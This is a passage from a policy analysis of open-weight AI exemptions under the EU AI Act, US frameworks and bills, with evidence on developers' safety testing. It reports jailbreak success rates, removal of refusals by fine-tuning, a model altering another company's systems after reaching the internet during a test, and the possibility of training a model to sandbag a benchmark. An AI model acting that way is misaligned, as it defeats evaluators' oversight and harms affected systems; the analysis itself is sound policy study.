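Supporters of the exemption see open models as a check on a few large suppliers. An industry letter from Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also points to lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, responded to calls from OpenAI and Anthropic for more scrutiny of open models by warning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models and would benefit commercially from that scrutiny, though Anthropic has joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans (SiliconANGLE,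 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*).

Open models also help defenders. A rural hospital could run one on its own computers to search its software for weaknesses, without sending code or patient data to another company. Outside researchers can study the weights and may find faults that the developer missed.

These arguments are strong against a ban but weaker against a 30-day test, because everyone could still download the model afterwards. The argument about competition still partly applies, because a month's delay and high-security storage would cost a start-up more, relative to its budget, than they would cost Google.

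The main argument for testing is that nobody can recall an open release, a point Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The August framework applied testing only to closed models.

MacCarthy (2026) uses Meta's Muse Spark as an example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Version 1.1, a closed model, altered another company's systems during a security test, after a testing company's setup error let it reach the internet. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to test version 1.2 less strictly just because people will be able to download it.

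#### Removable safeguards

People on both sides of the debate point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Tech Brew suggests this as a likely reason for the exemption, since a review achieves little if anyone can then remove the approved safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can also bypass a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it or training another model on its answers. His reply is only partly convincing, because the owner of a closed model can detect such attempts and close the user's account.

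The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do. Testers could remove a model's refusals and then measure the hacking skills that remain, which would show what a criminal could do with the downloaded model. If they found a serious danger, trusted partners would have some time to fix weaknesses in their own software before the release. But the review is voluntary, so the government could not use it to stop a developer from publishing the model.

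MacCarthy would go further and ban open models that fail a mandatory assessment. He argues that the ban could be enforced through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, on which most users depend. The ban would keep a dangerous model out of ordinary businesses but would not reach copies people had already saved or hosts outside US jurisdiction.

#### How developers might respond

A company could in theory avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, but one that sells access to the model is unlikely to give up that income to save a month and some security costs.

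Some open developers may want their models in the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a concern that customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". According to 凤凰网, officials shared this concern and feared that this preference would discourage American companies from developing open models. They also recognised that a 30-day test could hold back development. Under the August framework, companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer a model.

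If the exemption ends at the frontier, developers will face a different incentive from the one the EU's threshold creates, because they would find it hard to aim just below the cutoff. They can estimate where a model falls relative to the EU's threshold from its parameters and training tokens, but the NSA's threshold is classified. Officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer can still ask whether a model is covered.

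The developer could still make the model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would reduce the danger as well as the score, whereas trimming a training run to stay below 10^25 may not reduce the most dangerous skills. A less scrupulous developer might train the model to do badly on the benchmark while keeping the skill. To catch this, testers would have to fine-tune the model before scoring it.

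### Thresholds in California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Many models that the EU counts as posing systemic risk therefore fall below the state threshold. The model in the worked example would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and Meta's Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion.

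| Rule | Threshold | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Can waive three duties below the threshold, none above it |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Classified test of hacking ability | Takes the model out of the review |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
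| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for large developers | None |

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. Every frontier developer must then report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report. Those with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53's deadline depends on severity.

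The revenue threshold can work as an indirect exemption for open developers. A company that gives its models away earns less from them, so a well-funded laboratory could train a very large model and stay in the lighter tier. This does not help Meta or Nvidia, whose revenue from other businesses is far above $500 million. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed instead set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power. A free model costs as much to train as a paid one, so that threshold would have treated open and closed developers more equally.

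#### Federal bills

The main federal proposals also define coverage by computation and money. The draft Great American AI Act uses the 10^26 threshold but, unlike the state laws, adds a revenue threshold for the basic category of frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, drops that revenue threshold for the basic tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the bill's transparency and incident-reporting duties would start on the day a developer crossed the computation threshold. It supports the change because the earlier draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any duties. The bill also counts spending on AI development, which weakens the indirect exemption for developers of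 free models.

Larger developers would have to publish a risk-management framework. The largest, about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess them. A federal official could raise the thresholds for these duties by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each increase would free some developers from their duties, whether or not they publish weights.

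An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be much stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require every developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to have its models tested by a Department of Energy programme before release. An open developer would therefore have to have a model tested before uploading it.

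A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That could bring American developers more users without waiving any safety duty.

### Relief in return for safety work

The exemptions in the AI Act and the White House framework do not require any testing. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed one that does in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026). To get protection from antitrust law, AI companies would have to commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

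Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. If two companies agreed to hold back a dangerous model, a court might treat that as an unlawful agreement to restrict output. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security problems. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would let companies cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and copying of their models.

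This protection could be worth far more than the tens of thousands of euros that the AI Act's exemption saves. A company that loses a private antitrust case in the United States may have to pay three times the damage it caused. But getting this protection would also cost a company much more, because it would have to give away models that it could have sold.

To qualify, a company would have to choose a model for each date on the schedule, pay for or at least support the evaluation, fix what the evaluators found, and publish the weights. It would probably choose an older or smaller model to protect its sales, which might also be safer because such models are generally less capable. The evaluators would also have to test the model after fine-tuning, since users can remove its refusals that way.

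The proposal's effect on safety would depend heavily on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If a company kept its antitrust protection after a failure, it could avoid a release it did not want by leaving the problems unfixed. If it lost the protection, it would have a strong reason to fix them, but also to press the evaluator to pass the model. One solution would be to let the company miss a release date only if it published a different model that had passed. Someone other than the company should also choose the evaluator.

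#### A Chinese draft

A Chinese proposal links open-source relief to safety more directly. The Model AI Law is a draft by scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It has no legal force. Its second version, from 2024, offers developers two kinds of relief from liability:

- Someone who shares components for AI development free of charge and under open-source terms would not be liable, provided they publicly explain what the components do and what safety risks they carry.
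- Someone who provides a free, open-source AI system could have their liability reduced or removed if they prove that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

The first condition would make a developer write a risk statement, which takes little effort. The second would make it keep records of its tests and safeguards, in case it had to prove them after an accident. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, waives the duty to document testing.

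The gap between the two conditions could also lead developers to release the weights, the tokenizer and the code for running the model as separate components, perhaps through separate organisations, and claim the easier terms for each. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating any set of components that together make a working model as a complete system.

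## What happens to safety effort

An exemption can lower a developer's safety effort or leave it unchanged. An exemption that requires some safety work can also raise effort above what the developer would do without any law. The outcome depends mainly on how much safety work the developer would do for its own reasons, which varies greatly among developers of open models. Most of the evidence on these developers dates from before August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

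### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose safety effort s earns a developer bs, for example from customers who want a reliable model, and costs it s²/2, for a net gain of bs − s²/2. The cost rises faster than effort because a sensible developer does the cheapest useful work first. One more unit of effort earns b and costs s, so the developer stops when s equals b. In the table, b is 2 except where stated.

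| Rule | Effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 2 |
| Legal minimum of 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Minimum of 3, with an unconditional exemption | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum of 3, with an exemption that requires 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Minimum of 3, with an exemption that costs the developer paying customers (b falls to 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Any minimum below 2 | 2 | 2 |

The developer in the fifth row is better off complying with the minimum (1.5) than using the exemption (1.125), so it would choose the exemption only if doing so saved it at least 0.375 in some other way, such as on lawyers. Effort of 1.5 is therefore more likely at a developer that gives its model away for other reasons. A minimum of 3 would reduce that developer's gain to zero, and a stricter one would make it withdraw the model.

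Which row best describes the AI Act's exemption depends on the kind of safety work. For testing, the last row fits best. Article 53 prescribes no particular safety test, so the exemption should change little. For documentation, the third row is closer. A provider without the exemption has to write a file that many would not otherwise write, so the exemption should reduce documentation. The fourth row describes proposals such as the Manhattan Institute's, which would give relief only after an independent risk evaluation.

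Openness could also raise b. A developer that cannot recall a model has more reason to make it safe before release, and outside researchers may embarrass the developer if it doesn't. Qiu and colleagues count safety risk management among the costs that grow with openness, which implies that a careful developer does more of it for an open release.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

The calculation has only one developer, but most AI products pass through at least two companies. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari analyse a base developer and a specialist that adapts its model. The base developer brings the model to safety level β0, and the specialist then raises it to β1. Their payoffs in the simplest version are:

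- base developer: δβ1 − β0²
- specialist: (1 − δ)β1 − (β1 − β0)²

Revenue equals final safety, and δ is the base developer's share of revenue. If the two companies split revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 to safety. Final safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the base developer, to reach a safety level of 0.4. The base developer can stop all safety work, because the specialist still earns 0.04 if it does all the safety work itself. The base developer then earns 0.2, which is more than before. Final safety falls to 0.4, although both companies obey the law.

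| Minimum for the specialist | Base developer's safety work | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

When the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that for any split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum backfires. In their example with three specialists, where performance matters as well as safety, a minimum of 1.2 that applies only to the specialists lowers safety in two of the three products.

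The proposed remedy is to regulate both companies. If the base developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25. Both companies prefer this outcome to having no rule, but they cannot reach it by agreement because the specialist would gain by doing less once the base developer had reached 0.5.

The AI Act somewhat resembles the case in which regulation backfires, because a company that builds a high-risk system on an exempt model has heavy duties while the model's developer has few. But ending the exemption would not provide the remedy, because it would require the developer to write documents rather than reach a minimum level of safety. The documents might still help if they made the company's own safety work cheaper.

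The effect is also smaller when the base developer earns little from the model. If it gets a tenth of the revenue, it contributes only 0.05 of the 0.5 in the first place. A weak minimum can reduce final safety by at most 5%, compared with 25% under an equal split.

The result in this version depends on the strong assumptions that safer products always earn more, that everyone complies, and that the specialist can add safety but never remove it. A real specialist can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, sometimes without noticing. Nobody has tested the prediction on actual companies.

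### Testing before release

The broadest comparison of what developers publish about their tests, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only companies. It scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's main model as of May 2025. Two team members scored every indicator separately, and the companies could challenge the results. Five of the 13 had published the weights of their main model.

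Twelve companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four tested it for risks before release and published the results at release. IBM and AI21 Labs did so for open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI for closed ones. Wan and colleagues suggest the gap exists for commercial reasons, since good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue its developer.

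The open developers fall into two very different groups. The averages below come from the companies' individual scores.

| Share of indicators met | IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open) | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the model itself | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| Risks and risk tests | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 70% | 7% | 40% |
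| Monitoring after release | 86% | 10% | 45% |

IBM released Granite 3.3 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 under the same licence, Apache 2.0, and both models are below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold by the usual estimate. An exemption based on the licence would treat the two companies alike, even though IBM met all five indicators on risks and Alibaba met none.

A company's customers may explain its score in the index better than its licence does. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. These customers therefore ask for evidence, which raises b in the calculation. The four business-focused companies in the index scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers.

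A more recent comparison is less favourable to open developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, they gave these grades:

- **C+:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind
- **D+:** Meta
- **D−:** xAI
- **F:** Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu)

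All four companies that received an F are known for publishing weights. However, the experts could grade only what companies published or disclosed in a survey, and Z.ai was the only one of the four to answer it. A company that tested thoroughly but disclosed nothing would get a bad grade. This is a serious problem for a study of the exemption, because the exemption removes a reason to document tests but may not affect whether companies run them.

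#### One developer's own risk study

OpenAI ran unusually demanding tests on gpt-oss, a pair of free, open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its researchers wanted to know what a capable criminal could do with the downloaded model, so they fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on biological tasks with web access and on hacking exercises, then compared it with other models.

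The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The altered model seemed to add slightly to what people could already do in biology with existing open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

Testing fine-tuned versions of an open model is much more informative than testing the model as shipped, because users can remove its refusals. But OpenAI chose the attacks and the standard for comparison in its own study, and somebody may later find a better way to fine-tune the same weights. OpenAI also had income from closed models to pay for the study and a reputation to protect. A small developer with only free models has a smaller budget and less to lose.

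Meta did less public safety work for Llama 4, which it had released a few months earlier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published no assessment of the new models against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. They add that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

### Safeguards in the weights

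In autumn 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well three of DeepSeek's open-weight models resisted misuse compared with four American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

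The American group included gpt-oss, so open weights do not by themselves make a model easy to jailbreak, and a developer can train strong refusals into a model before releasing it. DeepSeek's models also had a licence that would satisfy the AI Act, and their training probably used little enough compute to qualify for the exemption. Training V3, the model they were built on, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

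Results for later Chinese models vary. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026 and which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Z.ai and DeepSeek both use the MIT licence, so the licence cannot explain that difference.

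Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly in a joint British and American assessment published on 23 July 2026. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot still published the weights within days. K3's licence does not qualify for the AI Act's exemption, so the exemption cannot be blamed for this failure.

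#### After fine-tuning

These assessments measured resistance to prompts. CAISI notes that such resistance does not stop people who run an open-weight model themselves from bypassing its safeguards.

Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which small, apparently harmless changes during fine-tuning made models less safe, and standard tests often missed the damage. A company that adapts an open model for customer service would therefore need to repeat the safety tests, which is easier if the developer has published the test questions and code.

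A 2025 experiment supports data filtering as the more durable protection. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far longer than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

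The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool retrieved. The experiment also tested only small models and covered only one kind of danger. Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder, since attackers and defenders read much of the same material.

A developer has to pay for a data filter before training starts, when it may not yet know whether its model will succeed. A provider without the exemption would have to tell the AI Office, if asked, how it had selected and cleaned its data. This requirement might lead a few developers to take more care.

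### What open weights reveal

The transparency scores support the lawmakers' argument that the public can inspect an open model, but only for details of the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The three less transparent open developers still met 75% of the indicators in this category, while closed developers met 13%. Anyone with the weights can check most of these details.

Outsiders can also fine-tune an open model to find abilities that don't normally show, measure how quickly fine-tuning removes its refusals, and study its internal calculations. A test run in 2026 can be repeated in 2030 because nobody can silently replace a downloaded copy.

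But no inspection of the weights will reliably recover the developer's own test results or its list of known faults. The developer also knows several other things that outsiders cannot learn this way:

- how earlier versions behaved, and what it changed in response
- which dangerous material it removed from the training data
- whether test questions appeared in that data
- what reports of misuse it has received since

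If a model's training data included the test questions and good answers, a high score in outside testing may show only that the model memorized them. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap, and only IBM published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

The documentation that the exemption waives would not give the public, including ordinary researchers, these facts either, because it goes only to authorities and to companies that build on the model. Only those two groups therefore lose information under the exemption. Outside tests would be a good replacement only if both groups could rely on somebody to run them.

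### Whether outsiders do the testing

Outside groups often test the safety of well-known models. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 reports on open and closed models by late November 2026. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and each of those two covers 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for others to check.

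A low failure rate on such a benchmark is less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one. Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon, for example, helped with chemical weapons in 5.7% of single attempts. If 20 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. A host can close an account after a few suspicious attempts, but nobody limits attempts on an open model running on a private computer.

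Open models seem to perform worse in some of this testing. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst in a new tracker, probably Gray Swan's, of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker compares models that differ in maker and ability, so its results cannot show that publishing the weights made the makers careless.

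Few models beyond the best-known ones get outside safety tests. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. Many are minor variants with hardly any users, and not all of them need testing. But Gray Swan's 78 reports include closed models as well as open ones, and they concentrate on the most advanced developers. An exempt model from a university or a small company may get no outside safety test.

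Testers have good reason to start with the most capable models, which can do the most harm. Those models are also the most likely to exceed the systemic-risk threshold and so fall outside the exemption. Outside scrutiny is therefore weakest for many of the models where the exemption relies on it most. Some models small enough for the exemption do get attention, such as the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested.

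Even a government evaluation may not cover safeguards. CAISI reported on how Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, performed in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. These results help show what someone could do with the model, but not how often it refuses harmful requests. In April 2026, CAISI similarly focused on ability when it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

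The timing of an assessment also affects what a developer can do about its findings. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, and published it nine days later. Companies could still use the findings when deciding whether to adopt the model, but Z.ai could no longer fix the copies people had downloaded. The K3 assessment came out before the weights did, so Moonshot had a chance to delay releasing them but was not obliged to.

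A company building on an exempt model can run its own tests before launch. But if ten companies build on the same model, they may all run the same tests, and a small firm may skip them. The developer could instead run the tests once and share the results. Outside testing adds an independent check, so the two are more useful together than either is alone.

### Response after release

The transparency index has seven indicators on monitoring after release. They cover rewards for finding faults, a way to report them, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, reports of security incidents and misuse, work with governments, and feedback from users. IBM met all seven, AI21 Labs five and Meta two. Alibaba and DeepSeek met none, but neither did two closed developers, Midjourney and xAI.

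These indicators measure whether a company discloses its policies, not how quickly it repairs a model. The Future of Life Institute's expert graders failed Z.ai on risk assessment but credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, so a company can be better at handling complaints than at publishing tests.

Developers of open models mostly respond to criticism in the next version. For instance, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has weaker hacking skills, about three months after the critical assessment of K3, which may have prompted the change. People can still use K3, however. It scored 32% on a test of developing software exploits in CAISI's evaluation, higher than GLM-5.2, so it will remain useful to attackers for some time.

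Nobody has published figures on how many users of an open model move to a safer version, or how soon, so it is hard to judge how much a developer's later fixes reduce harm.

### Companies, non-profits and public developers

No published comparison applies the same safety tests to all three kinds of developer. Wan and colleagues left out non-profits and universities because their practices differ from those of companies. The Future of Life Institute also graded only companies, and the open-weight models in the CAISI evaluations above came from companies.

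The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The public universities behind Apertus published unflattering test results but left jailbreak resistance to hosts. Their larger chat model's failure rate of 36.2% under known jailbreaks is not comparable to DeepSeek's 95% to 100%, because the testers used different questions and different jailbreaks.

EleutherAI's filtering experiment shows that a non-profit can contribute safety methods that commercial developers have had little reason to publish. EleutherAI had help from a government institute, and the experiment's models were research tools, far too small to count as general-purpose models under the Commission's rule of thumb.

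Too few published cases exist to tell whether freedom from sales pressure or a shortage of money has the larger effect on the safety work of non-profits and public bodies.

### Signing the Code of Practice anyway

An exempt provider can voluntarily take on some duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories promise to use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

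At least one developer with qualifying licences, IBM, has signed. By December 2025, it was the only one of the five open-weight developers in the transparency index to have done so, according to Wan and colleagues. The other four were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. OpenAI and Mistral had also signed. Their main models in the index were closed, but both had published other models under Apache 2.0. None of these companies is known to have signed to make up for documentation that the exemption waives.

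Signing the Code adds little for the provider of an exempt open-source model, because the Code repeats the exemption. Its transparency chapter does not apply to qualifying open-source models, and its safety chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. That leaves mainly the copyright chapter, which covers a duty the provider already has. Özcan and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's demands on most developers when they describe it as advising all general-purpose developers, open or closed, to adopt core safety measures before release, though a responsible developer might reasonably take that advice from it.

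An exempt provider that wanted to do more than required could fill in the Code's documentation form and publish it. The Code encourages signatories to consider disclosing their documentation, in whole or in part. Filling in the form would take little extra work for a developer that had already written a technical report, and publishing it would give companies building on the model information in a standard format.

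Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher than other companies in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues, one of whom also helped write the Code, do not attribute the difference to it, because it came out when they were midway through their work. More transparent companies were probably more willing to sign. Mistral signed the full Code but had the lowest overall grade in the 2026 safety index, which suggests that a signature is a weak guide to a company's safety effort.

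### Why the exemption's effect is hard to isolate

Developers differ in country, customers, budget and ability as well as in licence. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese, had the same result on 88 of the 100 transparency indicators, while Alibaba and IBM, which used the same licence, matched on only 31. Part of the overlap between Alibaba and DeepSeek is unsurprising, because two companies that disclose little will fail many of the same indicators. Still, anyone who compares open developers while ignoring where they are based and whom they serve could easily mistake those differences for an effect of the licence.

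A company's practices can also change while its release strategy stays the same. Meta published the weights of its main model in both 2024 and 2025, but its transparency score fell by 29 points. Not all of the fall reflects Meta's conduct, because the 2025 edition of the index was stricter and had 55 entirely new indicators, though IBM scored 95 on that edition.

Finding less testing on exempt models would also not show that the exemption had reduced testing. The AI Act's exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold, so exempt models are generally less capable than those with the full set of duties. A developer should do less safety work on a model that can barely write a program than on one that can help plan a cyberattack.

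Both indexes are too early to support the strongest conclusions. The transparency index covers models chosen in May 2025, three months before the AI Act's duties for new models began. The 2026 safety index uses evidence from before fines were possible, when a company that ignored the duties would have behaved much like an exempt one.

Researchers also cannot easily identify which providers use the exemption. Providers do not have to announce that they rely on Article 53(2), and a qualifying licence does not prove that a provider has omitted the documentation. IBM, for example, may well keep full technical documentation on Granite for its business customers.

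A better study would follow one developer through a licence change and compare it with a similar developer that kept its licence. Nvidia's move to the permissive OpenMDW licence in 2026 is a possible case, because the owner and the business model stayed the same. Researchers could compare the safety tests, documentation and response times for Nemotron models released before and after the move. The newer models will probably be more capable, though, and Nvidia might test them more thoroughly for that reason alone.
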